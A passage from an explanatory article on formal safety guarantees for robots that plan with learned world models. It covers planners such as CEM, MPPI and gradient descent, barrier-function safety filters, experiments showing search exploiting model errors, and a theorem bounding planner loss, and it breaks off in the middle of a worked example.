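# Formal guarantees for robot controllers that optimise at run time with a learned model

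## How robots plan with learned models, and what a guarantee has to state

Some robots choose their actions using a learned dynamics model, a function fitted to recorded data that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. While the robot runs, a search procedure called the planner tries many action sequences on the model and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost, which measures how badly the outcome serves the task. This search is a kind of test-time optimisation, meaning optimisation during operation rather than training.

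A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that the robot's behaviour will stay within stated limits, for instance that it will never drive into a wall. Control engineers have long had such proofs for machines whose equations of motion they know. With a learned model, the planner chooses actions using only the model, but the proof has to hold for the true system, which is the physical robot and its surroundings. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) review ten years of attempts to close the gap between the two and stress that each guarantee is valid only under its own assumptions about the system and its uncertainty.

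Most of the difficulty already appears in the simple case of a mobile robot that drives straight towards a wall and must stop before reaching it. The robot's state consists of its distance $d$ to the wall in metres and its speed $v$ in metres per second. Full braking reduces the speed by $b$ metres per second every second, so the robot needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. At 2 metres per second with $b = 2$, it needs 1 metre.

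### The model and the planning loop

If the sensors report distance and speed directly, the model only has to predict how those two numbers change. A camera image doesn't list such quantities, so designers often use a latent world model, a learned dynamics model that predicts in a compressed representation of the image. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction. An encoder $E$ turns the observation $o_t$ at time $t$ into a latent state $z_t = E(o_t)$. The model $f$ then predicts the next latent state from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$, as $\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$. Training adjusts $f$ until the squared distance between $f(E(o_t), a_t)$ and $E(o_{t+1})$, averaged only over the recorded data, is small.

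Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built an example that several later systems take as their starting point. Their encoder is DINOv2, an existing image network whose weights they left alone, and on top of it they trained a predictor of about 19 million parameters. One of their tests was PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target pose. Success there rose from 8% with 200 recorded trajectories to 92% with 18,500. The user sets the task with a picture of the desired outcome. The planner encodes the picture as $z_{\text{goal}}$, runs a candidate sequence of $H$ actions through the model one action at a time, and computes the cost

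$$J(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 .$$

The number $H$ is the planning horizon.

This cost is a distance between latent states, and it can be a poor measure of progress even when the model predicts accurately. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that two models can both predict perfectly yet rank two goals by distance in opposite orders. Stretching one axis of the latent space and undoing the stretch inside the model keeps every prediction exact but changes the distances. In the 100-step version of a simulated two-room task, where the way to a nearby point may lead through a distant doorway, one of their planners succeeded 13% of the time when it minimised latent distance. With the same model and a learned estimate of the steps remaining, it succeeded 73% of the time.

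A robot that executed its whole plan blind would have to live with every prediction error in it. Model predictive control (MPC) avoids this with a loop, which Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, describes in roughly these steps:

1. Observe the current state, or encode the current image.
2. Search for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost over the next $H$ steps.
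3. Execute the first action (some systems execute the first few).
4. Return to step 1 and plan again from wherever the robot now is.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, replanning of this kind raised the success rate from 74% to 96% in a task with a wall and a door, and from 80% to 98% in a maze. Each new observation removes the error accumulated in the last prediction. But replanning helps only while the robot can still correct the effects of earlier errors, and after a certain moment the robot in front of the wall can no longer do so.

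### Three ways to search

The simplest planner draws many action sequences at random and keeps the best. Honda notes that the number of sequences required grows exponentially with the number of control inputs. Practical planners therefore use the model's predictions for one batch of sequences to choose a better batch.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) does so by narrowing a probability distribution, as *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes. The planner keeps a Gaussian distribution over whole action sequences, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It draws $N$ sequences, runs each through the model and retains the $K$ with the lowest cost, known as the elite. Then it resets $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to the mean and variance of the elite and draws again. For the robot and the wall, the first batch contains plans that brake early, late and not at all. After some rounds, nearly all the sampled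 plans brake at about the right moment, provided that the model predicts braking accurately.

CEM needs only the model's outputs, not its derivatives, so it works with any model. But it requires a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds for one plan on a single graphics processor, using ten rounds of 100 sequences each. The method is still in everyday use. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) runs it inside an MPC loop for robot hands and starts the search from a distribution fitted to motions in the training data.

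Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) discards nothing and takes a weighted average. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, draw $K$ action sequences $U_k$ around the current plan, compute a predicted cost $S_k$ for each, and give each the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-(S_k - S_{\min})/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-(S_j - S_{\min})/\lambda}} ,$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the lowest cost in the batch. The new plan is $\sum_k w_k U_k$. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weights favour cheap plans. Three samples with costs 1, 2 and 5 get weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 at $\lambda = 1$, while at $\lambda = 0.1$ the cheapest sample takes practically all the weight. Once the robot has executed the first action, the planner slides the rest of the plan forward by one step and samples around that. Only the mean carries over, as *Exploration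 as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) points out: the spread of the samples goes back to its preset value every time.

Williams and colleagues used this kind of control to drive a one-fifth-scale car hard around a dirt track, replanning 40 times a second, and report more than 1,700 laps of testing. At that rate, 1,200 sampled trajectories of 2.5 seconds each require about 4.8 million evaluations of the vehicle model per second. Honda warns that averaging the good samples can steer the vehicle straight into an obstacle if half of them pass it on the left and half on the right.

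Gradient descent works differently from both, because it looks inside the model. When $f$ is a neural network, software can compute how the predicted cost changes with each planned action, and the planner then moves every action a small step downhill:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial a_t} ,$$

with step size $\eta$. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The record is mixed. On PushT, without replanning, Zhou and colleagues had 28% success with gradient descent against 86% with CEM. Sommer and Schilling found the reverse in the 25-step version of their two-room task: 95% for a gradient method that used 3,000 model rollouts per decision, 84% for CEM with 9,000. Where gradient planning fails, Agrawal and colleagues put much of the blame on model exploitation, a planner's preference for plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

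All three methods stop after a preset amount of computation and return the plan they have at that point, without evidence that it is close to the best one or that it avoids the wall. For a proof, this matters more than the differences between the methods.

### Actions, proposals and the model itself

Many robots already have a trained policy, a function that maps observations directly to actions, and a planner can also search over the policy's suggestions instead of raw actions. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with subtasks in household jobs such as making tea. When the policy's confidence is low, it proposes several next subtasks, a world model predicts the camera image that each would lead to, and another network scores the images. A tree search keeps the best branches and extends them.

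Re-ranking of this kind may be easier to guarantee than free search, but only if the robot executes a proposal from the short list, since a checker could then go through the proposals one by one. In τ0-VLA, a last model takes the surviving candidates as input and generates the final subtask, which need not be one of them.

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine a policy with a search over actions. The policy drives a robot arm until a monitor detects that progress has stopped. The planner then takes one action sequence from the policy and runs CEM around it, along movement directions common in the recorded data. This raised success from 40% to 60% on a physical arm and from 72.6% to 81.5% in simulation. Keeping the search near familiar actions reduced model exploitation but, by their own account, did not eliminate it.

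Test-time optimisation can also update the model instead of the plan. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a latent world model that takes one gradient step on its prediction error after each observed transition, then plans with the new weights. *T2-z* (2026) updates only a 32-number code that describes the environment and keeps all shared weights frozen. In both cases, a proof about the original model does not automatically cover the updated one.

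### What a guarantee contains

A complete guarantee states which system it covers, what property holds, in which cases it holds, and under what assumptions. Many claims about robot safety omit at least one of these.

A guarantee may apply to the learned model or to the true system. A neural network with fixed weights is a mathematical object, so a computer can in principle check statements about it completely, which is not possible for the physical robot and its surroundings. To carry a result from the model to the robot, control engineers usually write the true dynamics as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the action, and $w_k$ a disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues use $w_k$ for both outside influences and the model's own error. The proof then covers the true system only if the real disturbance stays within the limits the engineer specified.

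Among properties, the most basic is staying safe. It needs more than a check that the robot is not touching the wall at the moment. At 0.9 metres and 2 metres per second the robot has hit nothing, yet with a stopping distance of 1 metre it can no longer avoid the crash. What a proof needs is an invariant set, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside. A barrier function marks out such a set. It is a function of the state that is negative on unsafe states and, once non-negative, stays non-negative. For the robot one can write it down:

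$$B(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b} .$$

$B$ is the room left over after an emergency stop. Under full braking $B$ does not change, because the robot's stopping distance falls by exactly the distance it travels. So from any state with $B \ge 0$ there is an action, full braking, that keeps $B$ non-negative. A safety filter can therefore pass the planner's command if $B$ would still be non-negative afterwards, and brake otherwise.

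Stability is separate from safety and means that the state stays close to a target state if it starts close. Engineers usually also want the state to settle at the target. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory until the robot arrives. If a disturbance persists, the state reaches only a neighbourhood of the target, whose size depends on how large the disturbance can be. Barrier and Lyapunov functions are both certificates, meaning functions or sets whose properties, once checked, imply that the system is safe or stable.

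Stability and safety do not imply each other. A robot that oscillates around a parking spot half a metre from a wall, with smaller swings each time, is stable but may hit the wall on the first swing. A robot that never moves is safe but never reaches its goal. Some proofs therefore establish a combined property, that the robot reaches the goal and avoids every unsafe state on the way. Others bound the loss, which is the true cost of the chosen plan minus the lowest true cost of any possible plan. A small loss does not guarantee safety unless the cost function assigns a high enough cost to every crash. If the cost is a distance in the model's latent space, even a loss of zero may not correspond to good behaviour in the physical world.

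A guarantee can cover every case, such as every starting state with $B \ge 0$ and every disturbance within a bound, or it can hold with a stated probability. A probabilistic guarantee has to state the period or number of decisions its probability covers. If a controller makes 40 decisions a second and meets the guaranteed condition with probability 99.9% at each one, it may violate the condition about once every 25 seconds. A 99.9% probability of meeting the condition throughout a whole day of driving would be a far stronger guarantee.

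Written out in full, a guarantee for the robot and the wall might read as follows. From every state with $B \ge 0$, and whatever commands the planner issues, a robot with the braking filter never reaches the far side of $d = 0$, provided that:

- full braking always removes at least $b$ metres per second from the speed every second;
- the sensors report $d$ and $v$ correctly;
- the filter predicts the effect of each command correctly;
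- the filter acts in time.

The mathematics before the word "provided" takes a few lines. Every condition listed after it is a claim about a physical machine, which no proof can establish.

### The five premises

For robots that plan with learned models, such conditions fall into five groups. A guarantee for the true system needs all five.

Premise 1 is that the state estimate keeps the information that matters for safety. Two robots photographed 1.1 metres from the wall may produce the same image although one moves at 1 metre per second and the other at 3. With $b = 2$, the slow robot needs 0.25 metres to stop and the fast one needs 2.25, so the slow one can stop in time and the fast one will crash. If the encoder receives only a single frame, both robots have the same latent state, and any function of that state gives the same output for both. Zhou and colleagues found a milder form of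 this problem on PushT, where success rose from 76% with one frame of history to 92% with three. They attribute the improvement to the longer history capturing velocity and momentum. A proof would have to show that the latent state omits nothing relevant to safety, which a higher success rate does not establish.

Premise 2 is that the model's error has a known bound wherever the planner may query it. If $F$ denotes the true dynamics and $Q$ the set of all states and actions that the planner might try, the proof needs a number $\varepsilon$ with

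$$\lVert f(x,u) - F(x,u) \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } (x,u) \text{ in } Q .$$

Training delivers something much weaker, a small average error on recorded data. Suppose the records contain braking only from below 1 metre per second. The model may fit them very well and still be badly wrong about braking from 3 metres per second, and a planner that favours fast motion will use those predictions. For linear systems, Schoellig and colleagues show how to represent the error as a single disturbance set that covers all permitted states and actions. They call reliable estimates of predictive uncertainty for neural networks a non-trivial problem. A safety filter with its own simple model of the brakes can prevent a crash when the planner's model is wrong, but the filter's model also needs an error bound.

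Premise 3 is that the optimiser returns an acceptable plan in time, or that a fallback exists. The robot keeps moving while it plans. At 2 metres per second it covers 5 centimetres during one cycle of the 40-hertz planner on the scale car, and about 22 centimetres during the 108-millisecond planning cycle that Crosby and colleagues report. In the 53 seconds of the slow CEM search it would cover more than 100 metres. A plan that arrives in time may still be a bad one. Sampling planners commonly treat a collision as a large penalty in the cost, and Honda observes that if every sample violates a constraint, the resulting plan does too. The number of samples a given problem requires is generally not known in advance, and Honda lists a proof of closed-loop stability for this family of planners as an open problem. A fallback avoids much of this difficulty, because a robot that always has a braking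 command ready stays safe when a search fails, though it makes less progress.

Premise 4 is that safety continues beyond the planning horizon. If the robot is 0.9 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and plans 0.4 seconds ahead, a plan to keep driving ends 10 centimetres short of the wall. The plan predicts no collision, although a crash has been unavoidable from the start. The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states from which a simple backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For this robot, the set could consist of all states in which it stands still on the near side of the wall. Schoellig and colleagues describe predictive safety filters that work this way. If a valid plan existed a moment ago, the rest of that plan, with the backup controller added at the end, is still valid now, so the robot always has a safe plan.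 This argument assumes that the last step went as the model predicted, or within a margin that the plan had allowed for. It also assumes that a safe resting state exists, and a two-legged robot in mid-stride has no obvious one.

Premise 5 is that all this stays true in use. Suppose the floor gets wet and full braking slows the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second instead of 2. The stopping distance from 2 metres per second grows from 1 metre to 1.33. At 1.1 metres from the wall, the old barrier function still gives a margin of 10 centimetres, but the robot hits the wall at about 0.8 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking no longer holds. Changes in appearance alone can also make a planner that works from images less reliable. In the simulated tests of *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), a frozen world model solved PushT in 80.0%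 of trials under the original conditions and in 58.5% when the images had kinds of visual corruption that were absent from its training. On Reacher, in which a two-link arm must reach a target pose, success fell from 98.4% to 52.8%.

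## Experiments on planners that search against a learned model

A search can turn a learned model's small errors into a bad plan, because it tends to choose plans whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose that 9,000 candidate plans are equally good, and that the model misjudges the cost of each by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The plan with the lowest predicted cost will then look about $4\sigma$ better than it is. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, to explain why a larger search sometimes fails to give better plans. Real candidates are not equally good and their errors are not independent, so only experiments can show how much the effect matters for robots.

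### Executing the plan after every round of search

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the most direct test. They used the released versions of three latent world models, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel (LeWM) and JEPA-WM. In the main experiments, CEM drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and refitted its distribution to the best 30. After every round, they executed the current plan in the simulator, always from the same start and without replanning. They then compared the predicted cost, a distance to the goal, with the true cost, the same distance computed from the image the simulator produced.

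On the Wall task, a simulated agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, fell to 0.39 after 30, and reached 0.28 when the search ran for 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. At least one round produced a working plan for 122 of the problems (82%), but the plan after round 30 failed on 64 of those.

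Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails in the simulator. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier mislabels them. Their adversarial rate is the share of problems that a plan from an earlier round solves but the final plan fails. For CEM on Wall, it was 52%. Success fell much less with LeWM, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task. These are differences of eight and six problems out of 200. A low adversarial rate may also be partly due to chance, since one lucky plan in thirty is enough for a problem to count as solved. But on all 82 problems on Wall and Cube where the successful and failing plans could be compared, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

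The experiments covered thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. These seven include both CEM and MPPI and all three models. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, and in two of them it was zero.

Much of the damage on Wall came from incorrect labels in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position, even though its validation loss was normal. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After fine-tuning on corrected labels, the final plan succeeded in 82% of the problems and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 42% success in a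 test on 50 problems, so the improvement came from correcting the labels rather than from the extra training.

The Wall numbers are therefore a poor guide to how models with clean data behave. The study reports no such fault for Cube or Reacher, so it doesn't explain their rates of 16% and 47%. The fault is also a warning for anyone trying to prove something about a planner, because the usual check on a trained model did not reveal that the model was wrong by a factor of two.

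### Why the bad plans are hard to detect

Pham and Bera (2026) point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that minimising the latent cost does not by itself keep a plan near the training data. One remedy is to clip every action to the range found in that data. On Wall, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube the rate did not change, since only 3% of the actions had been outside the range. The bad plans there combine ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts, which limits on single actions cannot exclude. Clipping also lowered success slightly on Cube and TwoRoom.

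Another option is to flag plans that lie far from the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several such out-of-distribution scores. They rated each by its AUROC, the probability that a random failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a random successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the distance to the nearest training example had 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other scores based on the prediction reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. Scores based on the size of the actions reached 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

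The reason is that most of these scores depend on the predicted trajectory, which the planner has optimised to end at the goal. Suppose the model overestimates how well the robot driving towards the wall can brake. It then predicts that a plan that brakes too late will stop the robot 20 centimetres from the wall. That is an ordinary state, and the training data may contain hundreds like it. On Cube, 95% of the adversarial plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image is. Calibration on held-out data can set a threshold for such a score, but it can't add information that the score lacks.

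### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' own remedy uses the planned actions as well as the predicted states. They train a small second network $g$ on recorded data to infer the action taken between two consecutive latent states. During planning, they apply $g$ to the predicted states and compare its output with the planned action. If a plan commands a large movement but the predicted states lie close together, $g$ infers a small movement, and the planner penalises the mismatch.

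One complication is that these models make one prediction for every block of five actions. An agent that steps left and then right ends up in the same place as one that steps right and then left, so the two states at the ends of a block don't determine the single actions. They may still determine the sum. On TwoRoom, a network could predict the sum almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$) and the single actions no better than their average. The check therefore compares sums. With $s(a_t)$ for the sum of the actions in block $t$ and $H$ for the number of blocks, the mismatch is

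$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2 ,$$

and the planner minimises $\hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$ instead of the predicted cost $\hat c(a)$ alone. This adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time and leaves the world model as it was.

On Wall, the success of CEM's final plan rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Stopping CEM at its best round would have given only 0.56. Penalising disagreement among five versions of the predictor, a common way to estimate a model's uncertainty, gave 0.61. The results for all thirteen combinations are more mixed:

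| Adversarial rate | Task | Model | Planner | Success, planner alone | Success, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 52% | Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 47% | Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 32% | Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 17% | Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 16% | Cube | LeWM | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 14% | Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
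| 8% | PushT | LeWM | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 6% | PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0% | PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0% | PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check improved all seven planners with a high adversarial rate. It made five of the other six worse, and JEPA-WM on PushT fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues advise against using the check on those planners. An engineer therefore has to measure the adversarial rate before adding the check, which means executing many plans, including bad ones.

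The check is a repair and gives no guarantee. It makes the planner choose a working plan over an adversarial one only if

$$\lambda\,[\,r(a_{\text{adv}}) - r(a_{\text{work}})\,] > \hat c(a_{\text{work}}) - \hat c(a_{\text{adv}}) ,$$

that is, if the difference in mismatch outweighs the model's error in comparing the two. Nothing in the method ensures this for every plan. The network $g$ is itself a learned function with errors of its own, and the planner now searches against both networks at once. When the search on Wall ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check dropped from 0.76 to 0.65. Exploitation of $g$ would produce such a drop, although the study doesn't test that explanation.

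Replanning hides much of the problem. Under the released procedure for Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds and then plans again, CEM succeeded in 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, replanning helped less, and the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. A bad first plan doesn't lower the benchmark score if a second plan corrects it, but a robot in front of a wall may hit the wall while carrying out the first plan.

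### When a larger search helps

Other experiments found large gains from searching more. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a small CEM search, with 5 rounds of 64 action sequences, with the usual 30 rounds of 300. In PushT trials that executed a single plan with JEPA-WM, the larger search raised success from 12.5% to 67.4%. On Wall with DINO-WM, it raised success from 16.0% to 64.6%.

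That last figure and the 39% that Tian and colleagues found for a search of the same size can both be right, though they look hard to reconcile. Zhang and Li used a different trained copy of DINO-WM, which the developers of JEPA-WM had produced as a baseline. They also measured only the two search sizes, so they would have missed a peak in between. How far a planner exploits a model apparently depends on the particular weights, so a result for one trained copy of an architecture doesn't carry over to the next.

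Zhang and Li also executed all the candidates from the last round of each search. After the large search on PointMaze, the candidate with the best predicted cost succeeded in 75.7% of the episodes and a randomly chosen one in 76.9%. The search had concentrated on a good region, but within that region, picking the candidate the model ranked best worked no better than picking one at random.

Jia and colleagues checked whether each failure came from the planner's search or its scoring. For each failed task, they used the planner's own cost function to score a known solution, such as the recorded actions that had produced the goal image. If the known solution scored better than everything the planner tried, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen that solution if it had found it. If some failing candidate scored better, the scoring was at fault. On PushT, the search was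 at fault in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and in 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. There, the cost separated successes from failures very well when computed from real outcomes (AUROC 0.94) but hardly at all when computed from predicted ones (0.54).

Making the search four times larger improved real outcomes only in the settings where search had been the problem. Where the scoring was wrong, ignoring the model worked better. Averaging the 30 most similar recorded action sequences solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while letting the model choose among recorded sequences solved at most 87. The main cause of failure in a setting can also change, since most of the PushT failures became scoring failures when Jia and colleagues stored the models at lower numerical precision.

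Search failures are a separate obstacle to a proof, because a better model would not remove them. *IMWM* (2026) describes a test that replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, so every prediction was exact. With the same search budget and latent cost, the planner barely improved. Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, observe that CEM and MPPI get stuck when progress requires a movement that doesn't lower the cost, such as going around a block before pushing it. They grow a tree of latent states instead, and report a 20% improvement in success on a physical block-pushing task.

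### Retraining the model for the planner

If planners fail because they leave the training data, adding data from the states they visit might help. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in December 2025 for planning by gradient descent. In what they call online world modelling, they ran the planner, executed its actions in the simulator, recorded the outcomes and trained the model on them. This raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88%. On PushT and Wall, success stayed at 76% and 80%, and the gap between predicted and true cost didn't shrink.

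Their second method, adversarial world modelling, did work. It shifts each recorded latent state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model on the shifted inputs. Success rose to 92% on PushT, 98% on PointMaze and 96% on Wall, matching or beating CEM on all three. Each figure comes from 50 simulated problems. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the gain to a smoother cost function, with fewer false minima where gradient descent can get stuck.

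A smoother model is not necessarily more accurate, though, because the training target remains the recorded outcome even though the state and action have changed. For the robot and the wall, this teaches the model that slightly weaker braking leads to the same stopping point. Such a model may be much easier to plan with, but the training doesn't bound its error and may even increase it for small changes to the state and action.

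Agrawal and colleagues also found that CEM, unlike gradient descent, showed practically no gap between predicted and true cost. They measured this on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues later found no adversarial plans either. The results on Wall show that CEM does not always avoid this gap.

Gradient search on a harder task gave results much like those on Wall. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, starting from 720 saved states. Over the first 10 gradient steps, the true distance from the subgoal fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, while the model's underestimate of that distance had almost doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The model could still rank action sequences from recorded data usefully, but among eight plans from long searches it picked the best one 12.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

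They therefore let a second network propose plans and used the world model mainly to choose among them, with at most a few gradient steps on each. With five gradient steps, the success rate rose from 67.6% to 89.1%. This supports the idea that choosing from a short list is safer than free search. However, a success rate is not a formal guarantee, and the proposals come from another learned network.

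### When the cost is to blame

An accurate model can still lead to bad plans if the cost function measures the wrong thing, as Sommer and Schilling's work on latent distances suggests. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined this for LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where planning reached 94% of the goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The predictor did not cause this drop, since the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

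The weak part of the planner was its cost, the latent distance to the goal. This rose with the true distance up to about 80 units, stayed flat, and began to fall beyond about 120, so the planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. Singh replaced it with a learned estimate of the number of steps between two images and reached 98% of the distant goals without changing the model. With the original developers' weights, the same kind of learned cost achieved only 34% success, while a simpler cost, the distance between positions decoded from the latent states, raised success from 14% to 70%. These results come from one simple environment, with 50 problems per test and one training run per model.

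Among the models that Singh compared, those that predicted a single step more accurately planned worse over long distances. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. They split the prediction error into a part that all candidate plans from one state share and a part that differs between candidates. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those, correcting the part that differs improved the choice of plans more than correcting the shared part did, even though it left more total error. This finding has been difficult to turn into better control. In 72 training runs with modified objectives, some measures of the differences between candidates improved, but there was no confirmed gain in success over ordinary training.

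A low validation loss is therefore weak evidence even of good planning, and it is no substitute for the error bound in premise 2.

### Simulated benchmarks and physical robots

Nearly all these measurements come from simulators, because a simulator can return to exactly the same state thousands of times. This allowed Tian and colleagues to compare thirty plans for one problem and Jia and colleagues to execute 900 candidates per task. Such experiments can refute general claims. For example, one released model that loses half of its solved problems when it searches longer is enough to show that a longer search is not always safer.

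These experiments are much weaker as evidence that a robot is safe. The simulator stands in for the true system and usually produced the training data as well, so the measured error leaves out every difference between the simulator and the physical world. The success criteria measure whether the robot reaches a goal, so meeting them is little evidence about what it might hit on the way. The samples are also small. CEM with DINO-WM lost none of the 50 PointMaze problems it had solved, but a planner with a true loss rate of almost 6% would also lose none of 50 one time in twenty.

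Simulator errors can also depend on the planner. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited Cosmos Policy in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* Cosmos Policy is a robot policy, built on a video model, that jointly produces actions, predicted images and an estimate of success. They found a fault in the simulator's graphics code that silently replaced camera images with frozen or scrambled ones. It affected 0.67% of episodes when the policy acted directly and up to 65% in one unusually heavy planning configuration. Anyone who compared the two without noticing the fault would have wrongly attributed the resulting failures to the planner.

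With the fault removed, planning still didn't help. Choosing among eight candidate actions by the model's own estimate gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than choosing at random. Even choosing with advance knowledge of the outcomes gained only 1.40 points, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 3.40. In 82% of the states, all eight candidates led to the same result.

Planning at deployment clearly helped in the work of Crosby and colleagues, whose planner runs only when a monitor calls for it. They ran each of 3,000 simulated trials once with the planner and once without. The planner turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes (about one in twenty) into failures, raising the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. In the one task that got worse, the model predicted that the robot would grasp a thin bottle, but the robot sometimes knocked it over. A user who cares about average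 success would accept this trade, but a safety guarantee would not hold if any of the new failures ended in harm.

On the physical arm, the success rate rose from 40% in 120 trials without the planner to 60% in 50 trials with it, a gain of 20 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 36. The monitor raised no alarm in 16 of the 50 trials, all of which succeeded. The planner intervened in the other 34, and 20 of them still failed. Nobody can tell from these trials how many of the 20 failures the planner caused, because a physical trial can't be rerun from exactly the same state without it.

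Designers of physical systems often narrow the search as well. On its Franka arm, *RoboJEPA* (2026) plans only the hand's position and the gripper, keeps the hand's orientation fixed and replans after every two actions. This leaves fewer ways to exploit the model, but how many remain is unknown. Recorded robot data can answer part of the question. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) used such data and found that the distance over which a model can guide planning is no greater for real robots than in simulation. But exploitation concerns actions that nobody chose to take, and recordings don't include those. Measuring Tian and colleagues' adversarial rate on a physical arm would require about 1,500 executions for 50 problems. Every object would have to be returned to its starting place before each execution, and bad plans would have to be allowed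 to run to the end.

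## Theorems on how model error limits a planner

The experiments show that a planner can perform badly with an imperfect model, but not how badly it can perform at worst. Several theorems put a limit on this, provided we know how wrong the model can be about the plans the planner considers.

### Twice the largest gap

Take a set $\mathcal U$ of candidate plans. For each plan $u$, let $\hat D(u)$ be the cost that the model predicts and $D(u)$ the true cost. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, work with the model's largest error about any candidate, which they call the gap:

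$$g = \sup_{u \in \mathcal U} |\hat D(u) - D(u)| .$$

The planner executes the plan $\hat u$ with the lowest predicted cost. If $u^\star$ is the candidate with the lowest true cost, the planner's loss $D(\hat u) - D(u^\star)$ is at most $2g$. The proof is a single chain of inequalities:

$$D(\hat u) \;\le\; \hat D(\hat u) + g \;\le\; \hat D(u^\star) + g \;\le\; D(u^\star) + 2g .$$

The first and third steps hold because no prediction is off by more than $g$, and the second because $\hat u$ has the lowest predicted cost of all candidates.

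Suppose the robot in front of the wall has three plans, and the cost is the distance in centimetres between where it stops and where it should stop.

| Plan | True cost | Predicted cost | Predicted minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Brake gradually | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Brake late | 60 | 30 | −30 |

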